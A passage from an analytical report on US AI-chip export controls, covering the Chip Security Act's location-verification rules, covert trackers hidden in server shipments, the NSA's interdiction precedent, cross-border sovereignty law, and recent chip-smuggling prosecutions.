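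Commerce may use these powers but is not required to, so the privacy of an honest buyer's location data would depend on the department's restraint as much as on the law. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be. Such a record would meet that need and make the checks more useful, but it would also give the government more information about lawful customers.

### The legal difference from a covert tracker

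The Chip Security Act would create a general, public condition of export, whereas placing a covert tracker is a secret act of investigation aimed at a particular target. Both could give the US government similar information about a server, but they rest on different legal powers.

Agents who suspected a reseller would track a crate of servers from Texas to Malaysia. They would need consent, a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. An innocent reseller would have no chance to object.

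Under the Act, Commerce could require location checks without suspecting the reseller and, ordinarily, without a judge's approval. The rule would apply to every covered server, and the manufacturer and buyer could read it before agreeing to the sale. A buyer who disliked the check could order different chips. The Congressional Budget Office treats the requirement as another condition for a licence that nobody has a right to receive.

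Unlike covert tracking, the mandate would also impose a new legal duty on companies. The amendment treats any breach of its rules as a violation of the 2018 export-control law, so a company could face penalties for shipping a chip without the required mechanism even if the chip went where it should.

Under the Act, agents could still hide a tracker in a suspicious shipment, because the amendment expressly preserves the government's other enforcement powers. A failed location check might help them persuade a judge to issue a warrant for one.

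### The supporters' case

Covert trackers help only with shipments that someone already suspects. A general rule's main advantage is that it would also cover shipments that look innocent because a false customer has prepared convincing papers. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

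FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged the committee to back the bill the day before the committee voted. FDD Action is an advocacy group allied with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. It described the bill as requiring chip manufacturers to adopt technical measures against smuggling. That overstates the revised bill, which would let Commerce accept audits and signed statements from some buyers.

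Cotton's text also includes the commercial argument that if officials can detect diversion, they may be willing to relax export controls and let partner countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments". A trustworthy data-centre company in Malaysia, for example, might get its chips sooner because Washington could check on them afterwards. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would recommend where controls could be loosened for chips with security mechanisms. But neither text guarantees easier licences, so buyers would have to accept the checks without knowing whether they would benefit.

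Supporters can also point to a low public cost. The Congressional Budget Office expects that BIS would need ten more full-time employees under the committee's version, which would cost the government a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also found that the new cost to companies without a licence would stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which a federal mandate counts as expensive. But the estimate leaves out what pings, audits and false alarms would cost licensed exporters, because the accounting rules do not treat the cost of meeting a licence condition as a mandate.

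### Whether the technology is ready

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) brought the phrase to more readers in its summary of an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster.

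Foster replied that Nvidia had privately taken a different view. He said company representatives working with him on the technical questions had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Foster is a cosponsor with an interest in the answer, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

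Nvidia's conduct supports the case for a mandate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require non-US "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses communication delays to assess whether they are at authorised sites. This makes it hard to argue that location verification is untested, at least for the Nvidia chips that the software supports.

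The trade group's doubts carry more weight on reliability. A system can work on 100,000 chips with cooperative owners and still raise too many false alarms, or fail when an owner tries to deceive it. The drafters partly allowed for this by requiring, in both texts, only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, which excludes anything as speculative as the 5G design. The amendment also permits audits, and sending an inspector to count servers is an established method.

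### Foreign buyers' trust

Opponents fear that foreign customers will avoid American chips if the US government can track the chips after the sale. Nvidia argued similarly in August 2025, when it urged American policymakers to drop hardware controls, and Chinese state media have warned buyers about such tracking. A customer in a friendly country might accept a location check today but worry about what a later government would add to it.

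The 2025 bill gave lawful buyers some reason to worry. Its second stage would have required the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Secretary found any of them appropriate, the department would have had to make them compulsory within two years. These could have included a kill switch, and buyers would have had to trust that nobody would ever use it on a lawfully acquired chip.

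Huizenga's amendment drops that item from the study. It also states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip from working outside a set area) or a physical change to the hardware for location verification. This is a real concession to the critics, but it does not forbid Commerce to require such features, so cautious buyers may still worry.

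Commerce would also have to explain how its rules could work in countries whose privacy laws restrict the transfer of data abroad, and allow flexible arrangements where needed. For instance, a buyer who objected to software that contacts an American company might accept an annual inspection instead.

How many customers would leave is uncertain. A check the buyer knows about should damage trust less than a hidden device, and customers who want the fastest chips have few alternatives. The objection will become stronger if Chinese or other foreign chips catch up. To account for this, the amendment requires Commerce to compare American products with their foreign competitors every year.

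### New security weaknesses

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location functions could make American chips less secure. Attackers can probe any function that receives outside messages and sends back information. A flaw in such a function could affect every system that relies on the chips, including systems in allied countries.

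The objection was strongest against the 2025 bill, which required Commerce to assess the risk of new vulnerabilities only when it studied the second-stage mechanisms. By then, the first location checks would already have become compulsory. A security engineer would want the risk assessed before the checks were required.

The amendment partly corrects the order of these steps. Commerce would have to consult security experts before writing the first rule, and it would not be required to adopt a mechanism that meaningfully undermined a chip's cybersecurity. The amendment still doesn't explicitly require a study of new vulnerabilities until the later enhancements, though Commerce could do one earlier and probably should.

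The risk also depends on how location is checked. An audit adds no code to a chip. A ping needs software or firmware that signs a short message. This is a much smaller addition than a remote shutdown function, but badly written code could still expose the machine. The critics' warning is a good argument for publishing the code and testing it independently, but a weaker one against location checks in general, since data centres already run remote monitoring software that collects far more information.

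### What a location check misses

Neither a location check nor a tracker can reveal that a Chinese company is using a chip over the internet. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, raised this at a hearing on 3 December, referring to reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

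The amendment barely addresses remote use. The first study would look for ways to tell whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the compulsory checks would cover only diversion. Supporters can fairly answer that other measures address it, including the BIS rule of November 2026 and a companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act.

That reply is a defence of the Chip Security Act as one part of a larger system, but it also limits how much to expect from the Act. If Chinese developers can rent enough computing power abroad, closing the smuggling route will push some of them towards renting.

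### The bill's path to the defence package

In July 2026, Senate leaders put the Chip Security Act into a package of amendments to the NDAA, along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. A news report reposted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) described significant opposition to all three bills in the technology industry. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the technological rivalry between the United States and China.

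Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). They had reason to think it might work. A year earlier, Congress had considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers the first chance to buy restricted chips. White House officials urged members to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025), and Congress left it out of the final defence bill.

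The outlook had changed by December 2026. Cotton's original bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee, so the view of its chairman, Scott, mattered. On 3 December, Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

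Scott's endorsement came during a controversy over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Mollman reported that two days earlier, House lawmakers had questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than eleven hours about Nvidia's business dealings and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Scott approved the package shortly before opening the public hearing with Huang. The timing suggests the controversy helped the bill, but the bill had backers in both parties long before then.

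Congressional leaders had not released the final NDAA text by 4 December, though Faisal reported that they might do so within days. Faisal described the chip-security measure as a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, described it as a rule that every chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Her description is too broad if the final text resembles Huizenga's amendment, which would exempt many chips and might require only an audit for others.

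Nvidia's new policy requires overseas neoclouds to accept monitoring similar to what the bill would require, but the company does not appear to have publicly endorsed the bill. Nvidia could change its policy at any time. A law would also bind AMD and other chip designers, and customers could not negotiate an exemption.

The White House's position is less clear. The AI Action Plan favoured location verification, and Huizenga said in March that the administration had given technical help with the bill. The administration opposed the GAIN AI Act, but over a limit on sales rather than checks on where chips go afterwards. The NDAA, however, includes both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit sales and give Congress thirty days to block licences for other advanced chips. The administration could therefore support location checks and still object to the package. Both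 chambers must pass the NDAA and the president must sign it before any of the chip measures becomes law.

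## Whether hiding a tracker counts as tampering

Tampering means altering a product so that it works differently or gives an outsider access to it. By that definition, a smartphone-sized tracker stuck to a shipping box is not tampering, but a spying chip soldered to a server's circuit board could be. The dispute is mostly about cases between these two, especially the small devices that two of Reuters' sources described inside Dell servers in 2024.

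### Five tests

Five questions help to sort these devices:

- Does the device touch the product's circuits or software?
- Can it read data?
- Can it change how the product works?
- Does it stay after delivery?
- Does it target one suspect or all buyers?

A device that can read a server's data or change how the server works meets the definition of tampering. Contact with the server's circuits or software matters because a device normally can't do either without it. How long a device stays in place and how many buyers receive one affect the amount of harm, but they don't make a harmless device count as tampering.

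| | Tracker on the box | Tracker loose inside the server case | Implant wired to the circuit board | Location check in a chip's firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches circuits or software | No | No, if it has its own battery | Yes | Yes |
| Can read the server's data | No | No | Often | Has no need to, but this depends on the code |
| Can change how the server works | No | Only by accident | Often | Has no need to, but an update could add this |
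| Stays after delivery | Until someone discards the box | Until someone removes it | Yes | Yes |
| Target | One suspect's shipment | One suspect's shipment | Usually a chosen customer | All buyers of the chip |

A loose tracker could damage a server by accident. AI servers run hot and need strong airflow, and a battery-powered device that shifted in transit might block a fan or short a circuit. Such damage would come from the agents' carelessness and would not give them access to the machine.

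A tracker that drew its power from the server would be harder to classify. It could run for years without a battery, and a simple power connection would give it no access to data. But it would alter the server, and a fault in the tracker could shut the server down. It is fair to call that tampering, even if the agents only wanted to know where the server was.

The firmware check touches the software, stays for the life of the chip and reaches every buyer, so in those respects it resembles an implant more than a hidden tracker does. It differs from an implant because its function is published, which makes it part of the product the buyer ordered. The same code added in secret would be an implant. The five tests have a gap here because none of them covers whether the buyer knows.

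Supporters of the Chip Security Act rely on this difference. The AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund argues in *The Chip Security Act*, its rebuttal of the bill's critics, that a ping-based check would run separately from the customer's AI work, much as temperature monitoring does, and could neither read data nor disable a chip. That is true of a well-designed check, but a buyer would have to inspect the code to know whether a particular check met that standard. The rebuttal also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the bill merely does not require them.

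### The NSA's interdiction programme

The closest precedent for the trackers is the US National Security Agency's (NSA) interdiction of computer equipment, which means intercepting it in transit to add or change something. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the agency's internal newsletter, describes the practice. SIGINT is short for signals intelligence. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article on 13 May 2014, along with other documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

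According to the article, the NSA and its partners intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to targets around the world and took them to a secret location. Staff from the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, installed "beacon implants" in the devices, then repackaged them and sent them on to the customer. The NSA manager who wrote the article called these operations some of the unit's most productive, because they put access points inside networks that were otherwise hard to enter.

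In one case, a beacon first contacted the NSA several months after it was installed. The agency used that contact to break further into the device and explore the network around it. A fuller copy of the NSA article identifies the customer as Syria's state telecoms company, which wanted the equipment for its internet backbone. The agency then discovered that a mobile phone network used the same backbone. It began collecting billing records that showed who was calling whom and where they were, and obtained the content of some calls.

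Both the trackers and this programme involve getting hold of goods between the manufacturer and the customer, and both depend on secrecy. Anyone who hides a device inside a package or a server also has to close it again convincingly. Greenwald wrote that the NSA repackaged devices with a factory seal, according to Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014). Reuters' sources did not describe how anyone resealed the Dell servers, but a broken seal would have undermined that secrecy.

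The most important difference is access to data. A tracker's message contains its own position. The Syrian beacon's first message may have seemed to reveal just as little, but from it the NSA learned that it had a way into the network. The agency also gained access to phone traffic, which it had not planned for because it had not known the traffic was there. A battery-powered tracker in a server case could not be used to collect more in that way, because it has no connection to the server's network.

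The purposes also differ. The NSA wanted intelligence from a Syrian phone network, and most of its users were presumably ordinary people. Export investigators want to know whether a particular buyer has lied about a delivery, and their evidence may end up in court.

Export agents reportedly act under a warrant or administrative approval, while the NSA article mentions no legal basis. The agency may still have had one, since there was little reason to discuss it in a staff newsletter, but the owner of a Syrian router had little chance of challenging it in an American court.

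The NSA's vocabulary supports a distinction between hiding a tracker in packaging and tampering with equipment. Maass, in *Core Secrets*, quotes an agency document that defines supply-chain operations as interdiction focused on "modifying equipment in a target's supply chain". A tracker on a box does not modify the equipment inside. The same article cites documents suggesting that clandestine agents in the field may do some of this modification work, and it mentions South Korea, Germany and Beijing. A Chinese official who has read it has some reason to doubt that American agencies only attach trackers to packaging.

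### The disputed Super Micro story

Four years later, in October 2018, a second story made buyers nervous about servers in particular. Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spying chips on circuit boards made for Super Micro, one of the two server makers in the tracker story. According to SecurityWeek, Bloomberg cited 17 sources and put the number of affected organisations at about 30, including Apple and Amazon.

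Nearly everyone named in Bloomberg's story denied it. Apple said it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted weaknesses in any server. HSToday reported that the US Department of Homeland Security backed the denials by Apple, Amazon and Supermicro. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did the same. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and returned to the subject in 2021. In response, Supermicro (2021) collected statements from the heads of several US agencies. The director of national intelligence had seen no evidence of manipulation, and the NSA had described itself as "befuddled" by the original report.

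Super Micro also hired an outside firm, Nardello & Co., to look for the chips. MacRumors (2018) reported that the firm tested samples of boards then in production and of the versions sold to Apple and Amazon, examined software and design files, and found no malicious hardware. This is some evidence against the chips' existence, although Super Micro paid for the work and a test of samples could miss an attack on a few selected boards.

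In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security expert Schneier (2018) called the attack Bloomberg reported plausible but did not believe it had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of boards, a photograph of one would have appeared by then, and that there were easier and less noticeable ways to add a backdoor. The argument about photographs has grown stronger with time, and the central claim of Bloomberg's story is probably wrong.

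That argument also weakens the report of trackers inside servers, because Reuters published no pictures of them. The tracker story is still much easier to believe, because investigators had hidden trackers in exports for forty years, nobody named in the story has flatly denied it, and a tracker needs none of the delicate engineering that a spying chip would.

The disputed 2018 story that China planted chips in Super Micro servers matters here mainly because of how it may affect a technician who opens a server and finds an unfamiliar component. The technician may remember that accusation, and that the United States is known to have put implants in other companies' equipment, and so suspect the worst first.

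### The argument that nothing has changed

Hiding a loose tracker in a server does not alter the server itself. The server runs the same software at the same speed and does not send its owner's data to anyone new. If the owner removes the tracker, the server is as Dell built it. Removing an implant would be less reassuring, because the implant might already have changed the server's software.

People who take this view can add that the buyer most likely to receive a tracker is already under investigation and has little reason to complain. If a reseller gave a false destination and then found a tracker, the tracker exposed a crime but did not stop the reseller from using the server.

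The argument covers trackers on boxes and in packaging almost completely. It is weaker for a device inside the server's case, because it assumes that the device is only a tracker and that whoever installed it did nothing else while the server was open.

### The argument from the sealed box

The opposing argument is that customers rely on a server arriving as it left the factory. An AI server has thousands of parts and a great deal of software, and no customer examines all of it, so customers trust the manufacturer. Once someone has secretly opened the server, the customer has only that person's word for what happened inside, whether the person left a tracker, an implant or nothing.

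Cisco, the American network equipment maker, made this case to its own government after the 2014 disclosure. In Cisco's *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*, its general counsel, Mark Chandler, wrote that the company obeyed American export limits and should in return be able to count on the government not to interfere with "the lawful delivery of our products" as Cisco had made them. He warned that customers would otherwise look for suppliers they believed were beyond a government's reach. The chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that customers trusted Cisco to deliver products of the highest integrity to their doorsteps, according to eWeek's *Cisco CEO Chambers Asks Obama to Curb NSA Surveillance*.

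Chandler's complaint was about "lawful" deliveries to customers entitled to receive them, so it does not cover diverted AI servers. But agents have to install a tracker before they know whether anyone will divert the shipment. Some suspicions will be wrong, and honest customers will then receive servers that agents have secretly opened.

Part of this objection has a good answer. Customs inspectors routinely open export crates, and calling that tampering would stretch the word. Resellers open boxes too, so the factory seal never guaranteed that nobody would open a server along the route. By the time a smuggled server reaches its final buyer in China, the people who relabelled it and searched it for trackers may have handled it more than any American agent did.

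The stronger complaint is about the resealing. A buyer has a reason to check the goods if an inspector leaves the crate visibly opened or puts a notice in it, but an agent who restores the seal removes that warning. A buyer might reasonably expect at least the kind of letter that officials must leave when they take a sample.

One reader of Chandler's post suggested that Cisco ship its equipment with location and light sensors that would raise an alarm if anyone opened the box far from the customer. These sensors would be much like the trackers Reuters described, but they would make the buyer more confident in the equipment, because the buyer would know about them and the manufacturer would be responsible for them.

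On balance, secretly opening a server without altering it is not tampering as defined above. It does harm the buyer, though, and the government can't answer the buyer's complaint by pointing out that the computer still works. The harm depends on how far into the shipment the agents went. If they opened only the outer carton, the seals on the server can show that nobody reached the circuits.

### Trackers inside the server

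It is unclear whether the devices reported inside the 2024 Dell servers count as tampering. If they were loose and battery-powered, they left the computers unchanged. But whoever installed them had to open the computers and could have reached the circuit boards, storage drives and chips. Reuters' sources did not say how the devices were fixed in place or whether they were connected to the servers.

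Someone who finds a small electronic device in a server, perhaps with a battery and an aerial, cannot tell immediately whether it is a tracker. A tracker needs those parts, but so might an implant that sends stolen data over its own radio link. A data-centre operator who puts the machine into service therefore risks the company's data, but setting it aside means losing the use of equipment that can cost several hundred thousand dollars.

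An independent laboratory could settle much of this. It would record how the device was mounted in the server and whether it was connected to the circuits. A device with no connection, or only a power connection, could not read the server's data through its wiring. The laboratory could also identify the device's components and determine what it could record and transmit. It could compare the server's boards and firmware with the manufacturer's records, or with a server of the same model from another shipment.

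Even if a thorough examination showed that the device was an ordinary tracker, it would not rule out everything else someone might have done to the server while the case was open. Schneier's remark about easier ways to add a backdoor applies here, because altered software leaves no strange component to find. Comparing the firmware is therefore at least as important as studying the device. After the 2014 disclosure, Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* advised buyers on securing their equipment and watching their network traffic, which can reveal a compromised machine that looks normal from the outside.

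The components would not necessarily show who installed the device or why. If they didn't, someone who knew would have to disclose it. If agents used a warrant, the notice they must eventually give the owner would identify the device as the government's, and the court file could show what the judge had allowed. The manufacturer could confirm whether it had consented. The government could publish a general rule, for example that its export trackers never connect to a product's circuits, without revealing which shipments carry them. A laboratory could then check whether a discovered device complied with the rule.

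No agency has published such a rule so far, and apparently nobody has published an examination of one of the reported trackers. The resellers who found them had good reason to stay quiet, because taking a tracker to a laboratory would mean explaining how they got the server. Chinese authorities could examine one without that difficulty. Finding a tracker wired into a server's data connections would greatly strengthen the case that hiding it was tampering, while finding it loose would mostly settle the question the other way.

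### An American device on foreign soil

Tampering with a server is a separate issue from breaching a country's sovereignty. A tracker on the cardboard box might breach Malaysian or Chinese sovereignty without tampering with the server, because it would be an American police device operating in those countries. An implant installed in the server with Malaysia's agreement would be tampering, but it would not breach Malaysian sovereignty.

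International law gives countries more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The United States can make it a crime to re-export a server from Malaysia to China, but it cannot send agents to search a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur without Malaysia's permission. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule allows it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state does so when a suspect carries its tracker across the border and the device gathers evidence by itself.

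On the strict view, hiding a tracker counts as tampering. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* argues that a state has the exclusive right to decide who enters its territory and which official acts foreign governments perform there, so any unauthorised presence is a breach even if it causes no damage. The chapter is about malicious code in foreign computers, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a tracker, which is physically present and belongs to a foreign government.

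The chapter responds to the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Most of its contributors judged an operation by its effects, and in practice they did not treat merely installing code in a foreign system as unlawful. By that standard a tracker should also be lawful, because reporting a crate's position has almost no effect on the country it is in. Other lawyers go further and deny that sovereignty is a rule a cyber operation can break. However, their argument concerns remote operations and applies poorly to a physical object in a warehouse.

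American officials might also point out that they receive the tracker's messages at home. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar point in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), a challenge to Germany's monitoring of international satellite and radio communications. The applicants argued that this violated the sovereignty of the countries where the monitored people lived. The court found that they had not proved a breach, since Germany picked up the signals at stations on its own soil and used the data there. The case only modestly supports the American position, because Germany was listening to other people's transmitters, whereas export agents have arranged for their own transmitter to operate abroad.

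The same issue came up when American judges considered changing the warrant procedure in Rule 41 to help police search computers remotely. Richard Salgado of Google objected that police must respect other countries' sovereignty and so cannot exercise enforcement powers in another country without its consent. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020), which cites this objection, adds that investigators who enter foreign computers without consent may also break the host country's criminal law. A tracker does not enter anyone's computer, so laws against hacking probably would not apply to it, but a country's laws on surveillance or radio equipment might.

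What governments do also matters, because a general practice that states accept as law can become binding custom. *Tallinn, Hacking, and Customary International Law* treats police hacking to collect evidence as an area where states are already dealing with these questions. If police forces regularly gather evidence across borders and other governments tolerate it, that strengthens the permissive view. Covert practice is poor evidence of acceptance, though, since a government cannot object to something it doesn't know about. In its only known answer about the trackers, the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter, which is neither acceptance nor protest.

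### How European police handle trackers that cross borders

European governments have dealt with the problem more openly, because a suspect's car can quickly cross several of their borders. *Non paper on Cross-border bugging and tracking of vehicles and the EIO* (2024), a discussion document from France, Germany and the Netherlands, gives the example of a car with a police tracker that passes through three other countries and returns home within a day. None of the countries it passes through would have time to take over the tracking. EU law already let police continue a phone interception across a border if they notified the other country and it did not object within 96 hours. EU law had no matching rule for trackers, and France, Germany and the Netherlands reported that member states were struggling with the gap.

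National rules on trackers installed by foreign investigators vary a good deal. According to the European Judicial Network's *Measure Implementation*, a guide for prosecutors, France expects them to refer the matter to its own prosecutors as soon as the tracker is in place. Slovakia needs a request in advance so that a judge can issue an order. According to the same guide, Croatia does not allow foreign police to install trackers, but Croatian police will install them on request.

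In June 2026, the European Commission proposed to fill the gap by requiring police to notify another member state when a device that collects location data enters its territory, or as soon as they learn that it has. The proposal would cover a tracker in a crate because it isn't limited to vehicles. If the notified state would not allow the tracking in a similar domestic case, it would have 96 hours to stop it, plus up to 96 more if its own procedures required. It could also demand that data already collected be deleted.

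These rules do not bind the United States, Malaysia or China, and the Commission's text is still a proposal. But they are the best evidence for the strict view, because they show that even governments that trust one another and share a legal system want to know when a neighbour's police are tracking something on their territory. Several want to approve the tracking first.

A rule of this kind would work reasonably well between the United States and Malaysia. Agents would tell their Malaysian counterparts when the crate landed, or before it left Texas. Reuters' sources did not say whether agents already do this. They may, since BIS agents have inspected a suspect's premises with Singaporean officers. If Malaysia agreed, there would be no sovereignty problem for that part of the journey. However, four days is a long time to wait for an answer if smugglers can relabel a crate and move it on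 in two.

Notifying Beijing would not work, because the Chinese government considers the export controls illegitimate and might well warn the buyer. Realistically, American agents can either track the server into China without consent or stop tracking it at the border, where the evidence becomes most valuable.

An American court would probably admit the evidence even if the tracking had breached Chinese sovereignty. In *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the Supreme Court let prosecutors try a man who had been abducted from Mexico by people working for US drug agents, despite Mexico's protests. A position report from Shenzhen is a much smaller intrusion than a kidnapping. Diplomatic problems are more likely. Malaysia could become less willing to stop suspicious shipments for Washington. China could also copy the method and hide trackers in goods bound for California, and the United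 States would find it awkward to object after insisting that its own trackers needed nobody's permission.

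## Whether trackers catch or deter smuggling, and what built-in checks would add

The objections to hiding trackers are stronger if the devices rarely catch smugglers. There is plenty of smuggling to catch. In an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

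Tavenner does not name the source of the 450,000 estimate or give a range. A range matters because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Feldgoise explained that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, have used those reports to build statistical models that estimate the total. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, if the known schemes moved 50,000 chips, the total is 100,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden and 500,000 if 90% is hidden. The 450,000 figure is therefore stronger evidence that smuggling is large than of its exact size.

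BIS has modest resources for a trade of this size. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald described its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. They thought the $450 million that the Trump administration requested from Congress for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would still be too little.

The 30 AI servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 were worth $12.2 million, or about $400,000 each. At that price and eight chips per server, 450,000 chips would fill roughly $22 billion worth of servers. BIS's requested annual budget is about 2% of that, and it also has to cover every other kind of export the agency controls.

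### What exposed the known cases

The American cases below consist of allegations that prosecutors still had to prove when they announced them.

| Case | Alleged scale | What officials have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Export records, payments and messages on seized phones |
| New Jersey warehouse, late 2025 | At least $60 million in purchases by one company | Information from a logistics firm, then an undercover agent |
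| Super Micro and Megaspeed, March and December 2026 | About $2.5 billion in purchases | Encrypted messages, false documents and camera footage |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | More than $300 million | False paperwork and shipments through third countries |
| Malaysian seizure, October 2026 | $12.2 million | An inspection at an airport |

Much of the evidence against ALX Solutions, a small California company, came from shipping and payment records that did not match. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the supposed customers never paid for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Agents then searched the office and found messages on the defendants' phones about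 sending chips to China through Malaysia. Prosecutors did not credit a tracker when they announced the arrests.

A person gave agents the decisive information in the New Jersey case. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a Commerce Department agent, describes a network that bought Nvidia chips through front companies and declared them as "adapters" or similar parts. Agents were already investigating when they learned on 10 May 2025 that pallets of chips bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. According to a companion affidavit, also titled *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a representative of the logistics company told agents in an interview that day about 14 pallets in the warehouse and 26 more on the way.

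Two days later, agents went to the warehouse, one of them undercover, and saw workers replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fake company. BIS detained the chips. According to Fox, the people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million for their release. Agents could act before the goods left the country, so they did not need a tracker to learn where the shipment was going.

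The Super Micro case is much larger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $400,000 per server, Company-1's purchases would come to about 50,000 chips. If all of them reached China, they would make up about a ninth of the 450,000.

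Prosecutors did not explain in March what first exposed the scheme, but Super Micro's own staff had apparently become suspicious. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the compliance team held up shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. One defendant allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

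On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed new charges that brought Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, into the same case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, used several companies as a front for orders placed on behalf of Megaspeed and customers in China. An Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), called this the administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao and another defendant are fugitives.

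Officials have disclosed less about how they found Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleged that Lui had sold servers to the Chinese government. The servers contained Nvidia components, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The FBI official also thanked partners in government and the private sector for their help. The private-sector help might have been a tip from a supplier, or just access to sales records.

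Malaysia's seizure came from an inspection on 15 October at the free trade zone of the country's main airport. Fortune reported that officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which customs officers seized 72 servers. The customs director would not say where the chips came from or where they were going. Officers may have chosen the shipment at random or acted on a tip. An American agency with a tracker in the shipment could have supplied the tip, but no public evidence supports this.

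### Why no case credits a tracker

No public account of these cases appears to credit a tracker. That is limited evidence against trackers, partly because agents need not disclose everything they know when they ask for charges. O'Neill states of the affidavit, "It does not set forth all my knowledge", and Fox includes the same sentence.

Trackers are also unlikely to uncover a scheme, because agents reportedly install them only after they have a lead, to confirm where the goods go. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS gets its leads from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad.

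The ALX case is a slightly better test, because the prosecutors had to show that servers sent to Southeast Asia were meant for China. They relied on payments and messages in their announcement. A tracker report from Shenzhen would have been more direct evidence, so they may not have had one, though they may also have kept it back for trial.

### The search for trackers

The best evidence that smugglers think about trackers is the message in the same case about looking carefully for one. According to the Reuters story in Maritime Professional, it went to Yang Shiwei, one of the two defendants, and was about servers made by the Taiwanese company Quanta. The sender, whose name the court papers conceal, insulted the Trump administration and added, "Who knows what they will do."

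The two resellers in China who spoke to Reuters made a habit of such searches.

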